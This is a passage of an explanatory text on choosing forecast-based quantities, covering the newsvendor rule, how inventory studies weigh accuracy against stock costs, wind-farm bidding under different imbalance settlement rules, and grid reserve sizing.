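Unlike a road authority deciding whether to salt, a shop ordering stock has to choose a quantity. Operations researchers call the simplest version of this problem the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers in the morning and can't return unsold ones.

### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a small football club prints programmes for each home match. A programme costs \$1 to print, sells for \$10 and is worthless the next day. For every programme too few, the club misses a profit of \$9, the *underage cost* $c_u$. For every programme too many it loses \$1, the *overage cost* $c_o$. If the club orders $Q$ and demand turns out to be $D$, it ends up worse off than a club that knew $D$ in advance by

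$$C(Q,D)=c_u\max(D-Q,0)+c_o\max(Q-D,0)$$

To find the best order, imagine raising $Q$ one programme at a time. Let $F(Q)$ be the probability that demand is at most $Q$. The next programme sells with probability $1-F(Q)$, which gains $c_u$, and stays unsold with probability $F(Q)$, which costs $c_o$. Adding it pays as long as

$$c_u\,(1-F(Q))>c_o\,F(Q), \quad\text{that is, as long as}\quad F(Q)<\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

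The fraction on the right is the *critical ratio*. For the club it is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the club should order the 90% quantile of demand, which is enough to meet all demand at nine matches out of ten. Deciding whether to order each additional programme is like the salting decision, with a cost-loss ratio of \$1/\$10, or 0.1.

The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* applies the same rule to a baker whose bagels cost 10 cents and sell for \$1.50. Demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. The critical ratio is about 93%, so the baker should make 618 bagels. Making 500 would cost an average of \$48 a day in missed profit and waste, compared with \$16 for 618. The overage cost is usually easy to work out, but the underage cost depends on how customers respond when the product runs out. The chapter cites research on a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of running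 out, such as customers buying less in future, were almost twice the lost revenue. If the baker's customers responded the same way, the underage cost would be about \$4.40 and the best number of bagels about 660.

### What a better forecast saves

Let demand for the programmes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu=100$ and standard deviation $\sigma=20$. If the club orders $Q=\mu+z\sigma$, its average cost is

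$$\sigma\left[c_o z+(c_u+c_o)\big(\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))\big)\right]$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ the area to the left of $z$. Ordering the mean ($z=0$) costs 10 × 20 × 0.399 = \$79.8 a match. The 90% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, at 125.6 programmes, and ordering it costs 10 × 20 × 0.1755 = \$35.1.

The club saves about \$45 a match by using the whole distribution, even though the forecast is no better. This saving is another example of the expected value of including uncertainty. In experiments, people tend to order too close to the mean, so not everyone already makes this saving. Reducing the typical forecast error by 10%, from 20 to 18, saves the club only \$8 if it keeps ordering the mean.

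Suppose the forecaster with an error of 18 is overconfident and states a spread of 9. When the forecast is 100, the club orders 100 + 1.28 × 9 = 111.5. It expects to sell out at one match in ten but sells out at about one in four, and its average cost is \$39.9. The more accurate forecast therefore costs the club nearly \$5 a match more than the less accurate one whose stated spread matches its actual error.

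| Actual spread of errors | Stated spread | Order when the forecast is 100 | Average CRPS | Average cost a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none (club orders the mean) | 100 | 16.0 | \$79.8 |
| 18 | none (club orders the mean) | 100 | 14.4 | \$71.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 125.6 | 11.3 | \$35.1 |
| 18 | 9 | 111.5 | 11.0 | \$39.9 |
| 18 | 18 | 123.1 | 10.2 | \$31.6 |

If a forecast has an error of 18, any stated spread below about 12 leaves the club worse off than the honest forecast with an error of 20. The CRPS still ranks the overconfident forecast (11.0) ahead of the honest one (11.3).

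### Pinball loss and the CRPS

The score that does catch it is the *pinball loss*. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\rho_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.9$, each unit by which the forecast is too low counts nine times as much as a unit by which it is too high. These are the club's own costs divided by 10. In general, with $\tau$ equal to the critical ratio,

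$$C(Q,D)=(c_u+c_o)\,\rho_\tau(Q,D)$$

The club's extra cost compared with having perfect information is the pinball loss multiplied by a constant. Ranking forecasts of the 90% quantile by their pinball loss therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how much they cost the club.

The CRPS covers all the quantiles at once:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau\!\left(F^{-1}(\tau),y\right)d\tau$$

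where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\tau$. For a point forecast $x$ below $y$, every quantile equals $x$ and the formula gives $2(y-x)\int_0^1\tau\,d\tau=y-x$, the absolute error as before.

Half the CRPS is thus the average cost to imaginary newsvendors whose critical ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with $c_u+c_o=1$. Some of these sellers lose so much on unsold stock, relative to a missed sale, that they would choose to run out at nine matches in ten. For a calibrated normal forecast, the levels between 85% and 95% contribute only about 6% of the CRPS, so the score can easily miss differences that matter to the club. The overconfident forecast has a lower pinball loss than the honest one at the 50% level (7.2 against 8.0) but a higher one at the 90% level (4.0 against 3.5), and the CRPS gives much more weight to the middle levels.

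Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues argue in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* that sellers need methods that estimate the right-hand part of the sales distribution. A retailer with one critical ratio for most of its goods could go further and score forecasts only at the corresponding quantile.

### Goods that keep

Most goods don't become worthless overnight. A shop that sells tins of soup carries unsold tins over to the next day, and it usually follows an *order-up-to policy*. At each review it adds up the stock on its shelves and the stock already on the way, and orders enough to bring the total up to a fixed level:

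$$S=\hat{Y}+z\,\hat\sigma_Y$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the forecast of demand until the delivery after next can arrive, which takes the supplier's *lead time* plus the interval between reviews. The spread of errors in that forecast is $\hat\sigma_Y$, and the second term of the formula is the *safety stock*. The formula is the newsvendor rule for a normal distribution, applied to a longer period, with the cost of holding a unit as $c_o$ and the cost of running short as $c_u$. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) dates to 1958 the proof that order-up-to policies are optimal when customers wait for the goods to arrive. Later researchers turned to models with lost sales, which describe shoppers better.

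In *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019) tested how forecast accuracy affects stock. They used 334 monthly industry series from M3, the third of the public forecasting contests known as the M competitions. They simulated an order-up-to policy with 11 forecasting methods, lead times of 1 to 12 months, and targets of having stock at the end of 90%, 95% or 99% of months. They set the safety stock for each method from its own past errors. They ranked the methods by a single measure that combined the cost of holding stock, the service level and the variability of orders.

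Accuracy was a fairly good guide to inventory performance. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.78, and the same three methods came last in both. MAPA, which combines forecasts made from monthly, quarterly and other versions of the same data, ranked first for inventory and second for accuracy. But ETS, which automatically picks one model from the exponential smoothing family, ranked third for accuracy and seventh for inventory, while a plain average of three smoothing methods ranked eighth for accuracy and fifth for inventory.

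The variability of orders explains part of the difference. With a constant safety stock, each month's order equals that month's demand plus the change in the forecast of total demand over the lead time. Suppose the lead time is 12 months and the forecaster predicts that each month's demand will equal the latest month's. If demand rises from 100 to 101, the lead-time forecast rises from 1,200 to 1,212, and the order is 113. One extra sale has added 13 units to the order. This is an example of the *bullwhip effect*, the tendency of orders to vary more than sales. Two methods can have the same average error even when one revises its forecasts far more, and the usual accuracy scores do not distinguish between them.

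### When the most accurate method is not the cheapest

The fifth contest, M5, used 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart. *The M5 competition* explains that the organisers chose data with *intermittent* demand, in which many periods have no sales. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) simulates stock control on these data. It feeds quantile forecasts from popular methods into an order-up-to policy with various review periods and lead times, then adds up the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales.

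They found that accuracy mattered more when the cost of holding a unit was about equal to or higher than the cost of a lost sale. When a lost sale cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best, especially for products with intermittent demand and for relatively short review periods and lead times.

The critical ratio may be part of the reason. If the two costs are equal, the ratio is 50% and the shop needs the median, which is close to what ordinary accuracy scores test. As lost sales become more expensive, the shop needs a higher quantile. This is probably the more common situation in a supermarket, where keeping a tin on the shelf for another day usually costs far less than disappointing a customer. For slow sellers over short periods, the target may also be one or two units whichever method the shop uses.

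*Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026) compared seven models over 28 days of M5 food sales in California. Each unit left over cost 1, and each unit short cost 2, 5 or 10. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, was the most accurate by both RMSE and mean absolute error, and it led to the lowest stock costs when the shortage cost was 2. When the shortage cost was 5 or 10, a temporal CNN, another neural network, led to lower costs than the LSTM. At 5, the daily cost was 3.67 with the temporal CNN and 3.70 with the LSTM.

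In these simulations the shop always ordered the point forecast, whatever a shortage cost. The costs that Marik and colleagues report imply that the LSTM's orders were almost exactly right on average, while the CNN's were about 0.1 units a day too high. When shortages are expensive, this excess helps because it acts as a crude safety stock. Even with the CNN, the shop met only 63% of demand, though its critical ratio was 83% or 91%. Adding a sensible safety stock to either model's forecasts would probably have saved more than switching between the models.

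Marik and colleagues also simulated a distribution centre that supplies several stores. The centre orders the sum of the store forecasts and, if it runs short, shares out what it has in proportion to the stores' requests. They conclude that errors at the centre do disproportionate harm, because a better forecast at one store can't help if the centre has nothing to send. This is plausible, but they give no cost figures for the two-level system.

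The conflict is much stronger for spare parts. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 methods on the records of a logistics company in which 70% of the monthly demands were zero. They replayed 20,330 real orders and counted an order as filled only if every part in it was available. This standard is demanding because an order for five parts, each independently in stock 90% of the time, would be filled only 59% of the time.

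Stock based on the more accurate forecasts tended to fill fewer orders (rank correlation −0.555). On a sample of M5 data, where demand was less intermittent, Chin and colleagues used a related measure of service and found a correlation of +0.359. Some of the difference comes from bias. If customers want a part in three months out of ten, a forecast of zero every month has the lowest absolute error, but a planner who relied on it would never stock the part. Stock based on forecasts from TimesFM, a pretrained model and one of the more accurate methods, filled 54% of orders. The figure was 86% for Croston's method, which estimates separately how often demand occurs and how large it is, and which was among the least accurate.

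But Croston's method also led to almost four times as much stock as TimesFM. Chin and colleagues had applied the same safety factor $z$ to every method. When they instead used the factor that minimised each method's cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the reversal therefore reflects differences in stock levels between the methods.

Even at the highest safety factor tested, TimesFM filled at most 63% of orders, while the methods that over-forecast reached 97% or 98%. The safety stock is the factor multiplied by the method's own estimate of its spread, so TimesFM may have underestimated its spread, like the overconfident forecaster in the football club example. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) reports a similar conflict in simulated spare-parts data. Two machine-learning methods had the best accuracy scores, but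 Croston's method and two related methods could lead to substantially lower costs.

### Fitting forecasts to inventory goals

If accuracy is an unreliable guide, a planner can choose the forecasting model's settings by their effect on stock. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow, 2019) applies this approach to 229 household cleaning and hygiene products from a British manufacturer, with lead times of three and five weeks. The model is simple exponential smoothing, which updates its forecast each week by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error.

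Forecasters usually choose $\alpha$ by minimising squared errors on past data. Kourentzes and colleagues instead simulated the company's order-up-to policy on past data for each candidate value and kept the value whose service level came closest to the target. They then compared the two approaches on a final year of sales that neither had used.

With a three-week lead time, the new approach made larger errors in forecasting total demand over that period, by 9% to 16% depending on the service target, but it reduced bias by 32% to 62%. Service levels came closer to their targets, and the company ran out less for a given amount of stock.

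A less accurate forecast can be the better choice for ordering stock if it is also less biased. Suppose daily forecasts have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 20, and a shop has to cover 16 days. The random errors partly cancel, so the total is off by about 20 × √16 = 80 units. A bias of only 5 units a day also adds up to 80 units over the 16 days, but it raises the daily RMSE only from 20 to 20.6, which an evaluator might not notice.

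Some of the gain may have come from holding more safety stock. In the model that Kourentzes and colleagues used, a higher $\alpha$ also raises the calculated uncertainty of lead-time demand. For one product, the best $\alpha$ was 0.033 when chosen by squared error and 0.356 when chosen by service level. With a five-week lead time and the same weekly error, that change alone would make the safety stock about two-thirds larger. This can't be the whole explanation, because the new approach also did better at equal levels of stock.

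The approach has practical drawbacks. The service level changes in jumps as $\alpha$ varies, so a search for the best value can get stuck at a poor one, and Kourentzes and colleagues had to start the search from many points. The forecasts also depend on the service target and the ordering policy, so changing either means refitting the model. A finance department that wants an unbiased estimate of next month's sales might need a separate forecast. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) extends the idea by writing the order-up-to simulation in a form that lets a forecasting model train directly on its results. Battery operators also train forecasting models on the results of decisions.

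A smaller repair can sometimes remove most of the bias. Chin and colleagues noticed that Chronos-2, another pretrained model, rescales each series around its average before forecasting. For most of the spare parts, months with no demand pulled this average below half the typical size of a demand. The researchers rescaled around the average of the non-zero months instead, without retraining the model. Its error score rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but its bias almost disappeared, and the share of months in which stock covered all demand for a part rose from 77.5% to 92%. The share of complete orders rose only from 54% to 63%, well short of Croston's 86%.

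### Packs, minimum orders and delivery days

Even a better forecast of the right quantile may not change what a shop orders. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, gives the example of a product that sells 3 units in a week. A forecast of 4 is clearly better than a forecast of 6. But if the product comes in packs of 8, the shop orders the same amount under both forecasts: one pack if the shelf is empty, and nothing if 6 units are left.

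The two forecasts lead to different orders only when the shop has 4 or 5 units left, and the orders then differ by a whole pack. If the shop's stock is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 7, this happens a quarter of the time. Because the shop orders in whole packs, most small differences between forecasts don't change the order.

Large packs are common. Among 929 products at a European retailer that Kolassa worked with, only 168 came in single units and 381 came in packs of 12. Kolassa also found that 73% to 90% of simple forecasts of the 97.5% quantile for the M5 products, depending on the method, were no higher than 6 units, or half of the most common pack. The packs and the sales come from different retailers, so this is only suggestive. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) reports a consistent result, with larger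 benefits from a better safety-stock method for products whose weekly demand was high relative to the order quantity.

Suppose the football club's printer supplies programmes only in bundles of 50. When the forecast is 100, the club's best order is 150, at an average cost of \$50.4. Reducing the forecast error from 20 to 18 lowers that cost to \$50.1. Without bundles, the same improvement would have saved \$3.5. The bundles cost the club about \$15 a match, so a manager with time for only one project would do better to negotiate the bundle size with the printer. Kolassa likewise suggests that companies may sometimes gain more by challenging the constraints in their supply chain than by pursuing accuracy.

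Minimum orders have much the same effect. A shop that sells 40 tins a week and must order at least 200 gets about five weeks' supply each time. For most of those weeks it has no order to place, however good its forecast is.

When deliveries come on fixed days, some improvements in forecast accuracy don't help a shop decide how much to order. If a lorry comes every Monday, correctly moving 20 forecast sales from Thursday to Friday improves the daily accuracy score but doesn't change the forecast total between deliveries. The shop needs a good forecast of that total and a good estimate of its uncertainty.

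Long lead times make the uncertainty harder to estimate. A common shortcut multiplies the variance of one-day errors by the number of days, and *Forecasting* (2020) warns that it is unsound even when demand on different days is independent. The reason is that any mistake in the estimated average repeats every day. If a planner estimates average demand from $n$ days of sales and has to cover $L$ days, the variance of the error in the total is

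$$L\sigma^2+\frac{L^2\sigma^2}{n}$$

while the shortcut gives $L\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. With $L=n=16$, these come to $32\sigma^2$ and $17\sigma^2$, so the safety stock should be 37% larger than the shortcut suggests. A planner who makes this mistake could lose more than a better point forecast would save.

Finally, with safety stock, small forecast errors add little cost because costs are nearly flat around the best order. The football club pays \$35.1 on average if it orders 125.6 programmes, \$36.7 if it orders 120 and \$35.9 if it orders 130. If two forecasters' quantiles differ by only a few units, the resulting costs will be hard to tell apart, even if a long enough record shows a statistically significant difference in their scores.

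### Where accuracy pays

Accuracy is valuable when orders can follow the forecast closely and mistakes are expensive. Kolassa's main example is promotions. A discount can increase sales of bottled water so much that rounding orders to whole packs no longer matters. Customers are particularly annoyed when an advertised product is missing, and unsold stock can fill the shelves for a long time. Walmart runs few promotions, which made the M5 data fairly easy to forecast. Only 7.5% of the teams in the accuracy contest beat a simple exponential smoothing benchmark. Kolassa expects more complex methods to have a clearer advantage at retailers that run many promotions, so M5 may understate the value of better forecasts there.

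Products that a company sells in bulk or buys one at a time are also good candidates. Petropoulos and colleagues cite earlier research by Syntetos and others in which small gains in accuracy led to large reductions in stock. Kolassa objects that this research used the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company, and that a supermarket that restocks daily should not expect the same. The objection seems right for supermarkets, but it does not undermine the result for manufacturers and wholesalers, who order by the lorryload.

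Some companies report large gains from better forecasting. The practitioners' journal Foresight presented five finalists for a forecasting award in late 2025. The winner, the furniture retailer Wayfair, estimated the financial impact of its new system at tens of millions of dollars. Ipiranga, which distributes fuel in Brazil, reported smaller forecast errors and significantly better operating cash flow. These are the companies' own accounts, and the award was for impact, so they are weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. Wayfair's system also reduced bias and made forecasts more stable, so accuracy alone may not explain all of the gain.

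In the same issue, Johann Robette and Alexandre Warembourg simulate the decisions that follow from each forecast. An earlier simulation by Robette found that much of the effort companies put into improving forecasts is wasted. The two now propose that a company first identify the products for which a better forecast would bring in money, and leave the other forecasts as they are.

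## How much wind power to promise

A wind farm owner also has to commit to a quantity before knowing the outcome. In the Nordic electricity market, sellers offer power for every hour of the next day in an auction that closes at noon, so they rely on wind forecasts for 13 to 37 hours ahead (Pinson, 2013, *Wind Energy*).

The farm's output in a given hour almost never equals the amount promised, and the difference is called the *imbalance*. The grid operator has to keep supply equal to demand at every moment, so it pays other producers to generate more when power is short and arranges for them to generate less when there is too much. Afterwards it buys any surplus from the wind farm or charges it for any shortfall. The rules for setting those two prices determine how much the farm should promise, and even whether a wind forecast is useful to it.

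### Separate prices for surplus and shortfall

Suppose the day-ahead price is €50 per MWh. The operator pays only €46 for each surplus MWh, so promising too little costs the farm €4 per MWh. It charges €62 for each missing MWh, so promising too much costs €12. If $y$ is the output, $x$ the promise, and $c_s$ and $c_m$ the costs of a surplus and a missing MWh, the farm's revenue is

$$50\,y-c_s\max(y-x,0)-c_m\max(x-y,0)$$

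The farm can't influence the first term. The other two are the newsvendor's costs, with a surplus in place of a missed sale and a shortfall in place of unsold stock. By the newsvendor rule, the farm should choose its promise so that

$$F(x)=\frac{c_s}{c_s+c_m}=\frac{4}{4+12}=0.25$$

which means promising the 25% quantile of its output.

If the output is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80 MWh, the 25% quantile is 35 MWh. Promising that much costs the farm an average of €90 an hour in imbalance, while promising the median of 50 MWh costs €120. The €30 difference is about 1% of the €2,500 average revenue with a perfect forecast. As with the football club, it is still more than the farm would save with a 10% narrower forecast range, which is at most €12 an hour.

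### When the penalties are uncertain

Unlike the football club in the previous section, which knew what a programme cost to print, a wind farm's owner doesn't know the penalties at noon the day before, because they depend on the state of the whole grid. Under *two-price settlement*, the grid operator penalises only imbalances that make the grid's overall imbalance worse. If the grid has too much power, a farm with a surplus receives less than the day-ahead price for it, and a farm with a shortfall pays the day-ahead price. If the grid has too little, a farm with a shortfall pays more than the day-ahead price, and a farm with a surplus receives the day-ahead price.

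The €4 and €12 must therefore be averages that include the hours with no penalty. They could arise if the grid had too much power half the time, with a surplus penalty of €8, and too little the other half, with a shortfall penalty of €24. A farm that considered only how often each penalty applied would then promise the median.

Estimates of these averages from past prices can be badly wrong. Suppose the farm's operator expects €4 and €12, but the true averages for the coming months are €12 and €4.

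| Promise | Average cost if the estimate is right | Average cost if the penalties are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 35 MWh (25% quantile) | €90 | €210 |
| 44 MWh (40% quantile) | €101 | €149 |
| 50 MWh (mean) | €120 | €120 |

Only a promise equal to the mean has the same expected cost however the total of €16 is divided between the two penalties. Surpluses and shortfalls around the mean are equally large on average, so swapping the penalties does not change the expected cost.

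Pinson (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Trading Strategies for Renewable Energy Producers*, turns this into a bidding rule. The seller chooses a margin around the estimated quantile level, say 25% plus or minus 15 points, and prepares for the worst case in that range. The best promise is then the mean if the range includes it, and otherwise the quantile in the range closest to the mean, which in this example is the 40% quantile. In a simulation where the seller had only ten past observations from which to estimate the level, the rule recovered 40% of the loss due to the poor estimate. A version with a narrower margin near the 50% level recovered 60%. With 40 observations, the simpler version gave almost no benefit.

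Pinson also tested the rule on a group of French wind farms over 600 days, using real output and prices.

| Bidding method | Revenue per MWh generated |
|---|---|
| Perfect forecast of output | €31.63 |
| Estimated quantile | €29.25 |
| Best version of the cautious rule | €29.36 |

Promising the estimated quantile already earned 92% of what a perfect forecast would have. The cautious rule closed about 5% of the remaining gap, which would bring a 100 MW farm nearly €40,000 more a year just by changing the formula. The test does not include a farm that promises its mean forecast, so it doesn't measure the value of the probabilistic forecast itself. The penalties were also partly artificial, because France gave up two-price settlement during the period and Pinson set to zero the penalties that would have become rewards.

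### One price for every imbalance

Most European markets have made the same change. Under *one-price settlement*, the operator uses a single imbalance price for surpluses and shortfalls alike. If $\pi_D$ is the day-ahead price and $\pi_B$ the imbalance price, revenue is

$$\pi_D\,x+\pi_B\,(y-x)=\pi_B\,y+(\pi_D-\pi_B)\,x$$

For a farm too small to influence prices, revenue is linear in the promise $x$. Each additional MWh promised earns the day-ahead price and forgoes the imbalance price, however much the farm produces. The farm should therefore promise its entire capacity if it expects the day-ahead price to be higher than the imbalance price, and nothing if it expects it to be lower.

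Suppose a wind farm can produce up to 100 MWh in an hour and expects to produce 50. The day-ahead price is €50 per MWh and the expected imbalance price is €47. If output and prices are unrelated, the farm earns €2,500 on average by promising 50 MWh, and €2,650 by promising 100 and buying back any shortfall. A perfect wind forecast would be worth nothing to this farm, because the farm would still promise 100 MWh.

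A wind forecast can still help if it predicts the price difference. When wind farms across a country produce less than they promised, the grid runs short and the imbalance price tends to rise, so a producer can benefit from predicting other producers' forecast errors.

Ordinary forecast errors also cost little under one-price settlement. A farm that promises its mean forecast gains from some errors and loses from others. These gains and losses cancel out in the long run if the errors are unrelated to the price difference, which averages zero. *Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance* (2020) reports a similar result for electricity demand in the Nordic market. In simulations over four years, the errors of a good forecasting model cost a supplier only €0.53 a year per house, and most of that came from a few price spikes. The study concludes that one-price settlement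 gives only very weak incentives to forecast better.

### What keeps sellers close to their forecasts

In practice, wind producers often offer their expected output, as *Internal hydro- and wind portfolio optimisation in real-time market operations* (2021) notes of the Nordic market. One reason is that European law makes each market participant, or a company acting for it, responsible for keeping its sales and physical supply in balance. A wind farm that promises 100 MWh while expecting to produce 50 is at odds with that duty, even if market prices make that promise profitable.

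Risk is another reason. Imbalance prices are very hard to forecast a day ahead, and an all-or-nothing seller who gets the direction wrong loses on a large volume. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*, add a limit $\alpha$ on the expected squared imbalance. If the output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the limit requires

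$$(x-\mu)^2+\sigma^2\le\alpha, \quad\text{so that}\quad |x-\mu|\le\sqrt{\alpha-\sigma^2}$$

The best promise is then at one end of this range, or at zero or full capacity if the range extends that far. The expected price difference determines which end.

This makes the wind forecast useful again. Suppose $\mu$ is 50 MWh, $\sigma$ is 15 MWh and the farm accepts a typical imbalance of 25 MWh. It can deviate from its forecast by √(625 − 225) = 20 MWh, so it promises 70 MWh if it expects the day-ahead price to be higher. If a better forecast reduces $\sigma$ to 7 MWh, the permitted deviation rises to 24 MWh. With an expected price difference of €3 per MWh, the improvement is worth €12 an hour, because the farm can use more of its risk allowance to bet on prices.

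Bruninx and colleagues tested this approach on an offshore wind farm in Belgium in the first half of 2024. They compared five strategies, from promising the mean forecast to all-or-nothing. The profits are an upper bound because they were calculated with actual prices instead of price forecasts. When the researchers assumed that the farm had no effect on prices, larger deviations always brought higher profits.

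They then recalculated the imbalance price for each strategy from the offers that other producers had made to the grid operator. All-or-nothing bidding now led to substantial long-term losses, even though it had used the actual historical prices. The farm's capacity was above 100 MW, and the grid's total imbalance was below 100 MW in either direction almost 58% of the time, so a large enough deviation by the farm could turn a national shortage into a surplus and a reward into a penalty. The most cautious of the strategies that deviated from the forecast still earned more than promising the mean.

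Finally, many markets let sellers trade again during the day, after the day-ahead promise, when they have newer forecasts. If a farm has promised 50 MWh and the evening forecast is 40 MWh, it can buy 10 MWh from another producer. At €53 per MWh, this costs €30 more than the farm earned on those 10 MWh, but the farm is no longer exposed to the imbalance price on them. Forecast accuracy a few hours ahead may then matter more for settlement than accuracy the day before.

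### A contest with real prices

Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, compare forecasting and bidding skill on the same data. Every day for three months in 2024, teams forecast the next day's output of a large British offshore wind farm and the solar panels of eastern England, about 3.6 GW together. They also decided how much to sell for each half-hour. Britain has one-price settlement, and the organisers added a price effect, in which each MWh of a team's surplus lowered its imbalance price by £0.07 and each MWh of shortfall raised it by the same amount. Revenue was therefore

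$$\pi_D\,y+(\pi_B-\pi_D)(y-x)-0.07\,(y-x)^2$$

The squared term ends the all-or-nothing result. Setting the derivative of the expected revenue to zero gives the best promise:

$$x^*=\mathbb{E}[y]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi_B-\pi_D]}{0.14}$$

A team that expects the imbalance price to be £7 above the day-ahead price should hold back 50 MWh. As with the squared-gap cost in the first section, it needs only the mean output and the mean price difference. The rest of the distribution matters only to a team that wants to limit its risk. Forecast errors still cost an average of 0.07 × 60² = £252 per half-hour if they are unrelated to the price difference and have a standard deviation of 60 MWh.

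The organisers scored the forecasts by their average pinball loss over nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. Some teams promised their median forecast, while others adjusted it for expected prices.

| Team | Pinball loss (MWh) | Revenue (£ million) | Usual promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 88.88 | Adjusted for prices |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 88.07 | Median forecast |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 88.29 | Median forecast |
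| BridgeForCast | 25.34 | 87.67 | Median forecast |
| Ihubex | 29.22 | 87.64 | Adjusted for prices |

Teams with better forecasts usually earned more. Among the stronger teams, each 1 MWh reduction in pinball loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months. But Ihubex earned almost as much as BridgeForCast even though its pinball loss was 15% higher. The LSEG Power Team, with a pinball loss of 25.74, forecast nearly as well as BridgeForCast but earned about £2 million less.

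Rnt earned more than UI BUD despite a worse score. Browell and colleagues suggest this was because Rnt used its own AI weather models, which few traders use, so its errors were probably less like everyone else's. When the whole country is short of power, a seller who is also short has to buy at a high price, while one with a surplus sells at a high price. Rnt was on the profitable side of the price difference in 48.9% of half-hours, two percentage points more often than other teams that promised their median. Pinball loss can't measure this advantage because it compares each forecast only with the output, not with other sellers' errors.

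SVK won both the forecasting and the trading prizes. It calculated the best promise for each past half-hour and trained a model to predict it directly from its forecasts of output, the time of day and year, and average prices. SVK, Ihubex and a student team called GEB each gained more than £500,000 by promising amounts other than their median forecasts. Based on the contest's relationship between forecast score and revenue, that was worth as much as improving the forecast by over 10%. No other team gained more than £150,000 in this way. The extra revenue also came with more risk. In the worst 5% of half-hours, SVK lost at least £591, compared with at least £43 for Rnt.

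A team that promised exactly what the wind and solar farms went on to produce would have earned £92.0 million, only £3.2 million more than SVK. If it had also known the prices in advance, it would have earned another £13.2 million, for a total of £105.2 million. That is about four times what SVK could still have gained from a perfect output forecast, though nobody could capture more than a fraction of it. The contest also left out trading during the day, which would probably have reduced the cost of forecast errors further.

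### What the grid operator needs from a forecast

The grid operator has to cover the remaining imbalance, however little a wind farm gains from accuracy. It does this by paying power stations and other suppliers in advance to stand ready, which provides *operating reserve*. To decide how much reserve to buy, the operator can combine the probability distributions of demand forecast errors, wind and solar forecast errors, and power station breakdowns, then buy enough to cover, say, 99.9% of possible shortfalls. The operator therefore needs a quantile far out in the tail of the combined distribution, whereas a wind farm under two-price settlement might need the 25% quantile of its own output.

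A better forecast can therefore be worth very different amounts to a wind farm and to the system operator. Imagine 100 wind farms whose errors each have a standard deviation of 10 MW. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, they largely cancel, and the operator needs about 309 MW of reserve to cover shortfalls 99.9% of the time. If one farm cuts its error by 10%, the operator needs only 0.3 MW less. But if all the farms use the same weather forecast and make identical errors, the operator needs 3,090 MW, and a 10% improvement in that forecast saves 309 MW. Under one-price settlement, small farms might have no reason to pay for the better forecast.

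Elia, the Belgian grid operator, used to fix its reserve requirement once a year, so it held enough for very windy days even on calm days. In *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, De Vos, Stevens and colleagues tested a method that uses forecasts to set the requirement a day ahead. The method finds past periods with similar forecasts of wind, sun and demand, uses them to estimate the distribution of the next day's imbalance, adds the risk of breakdowns, and sets the requirement at the quantile that gives 99.9% reliability.

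In simulations of the Belgian grid in 2020, the yearly method required 1,417 MW of reserve against shortfalls at all times. The daily method required an average of 1,353 to 1,365 MW, depending on how it selected similar periods. The amount varied from about 1,200 MW on calm days to 1,616 MW on risky ones. Reserve against surpluses fell by a similar amount. De Vos and colleagues, some of whom worked at Elia, estimated that the daily method would save €2.5 million to €3 million a year, and that the system would cost €0.85 million to €1.1 million a year to build and run.

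A little of the saving would have come from accepting slightly more risk, because the yearly method covered imbalances 99.93% of the time, more than the target, and the daily one 99.89% or 99.90%. A simpler method that only tracked which power stations and cables could fail the next day saved €1.5 million to €1.7 million, so forecasting the other imbalances added roughly €1 million. Large nuclear units limited the benefit, because Elia had to be ready for one of them to fail on any day. In a simulation of 2027 without those units, the daily method reduced the reserve against shortfalls by 98 to 124 MW, about twice as much as in 2020.

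These savings are projected, but the method did go into use. Elia's *Study on the daily prediction of non-contracted balancing energy bids* (2021) describes reserve needs that Elia was already setting daily. In Britain, NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* reports that early trials of a similar tool required 300 MW less reserve on average.

The operator's savings go to the grid's users, and a wind farm whose better forecasts helped produce them receives almost none of the money. Two-price settlement gives the farm a stronger reason to be accurate, because no promise earns more than one that exactly matches its output. But the penalty can exceed the harm the farm's error causes, because the farm is penalised even when other participants' errors mostly cancel it out. One-price settlement pays for imbalances that help the grid, which can lower the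 operator's costs as long as sellers correctly predict whether the grid will have too little or too much power and don't all bet the same way.

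## How much water to release from a reservoir

A reservoir operator's decisions are linked because water released in March is no longer there in August. The best release in March therefore depends on inflows that won't be known for months. Battery operators face the same problem over hours. A wind farm's operator can't keep today's power for tomorrow, so how much to promise for each hour is mostly a separate decision.

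### Storage, release and spill

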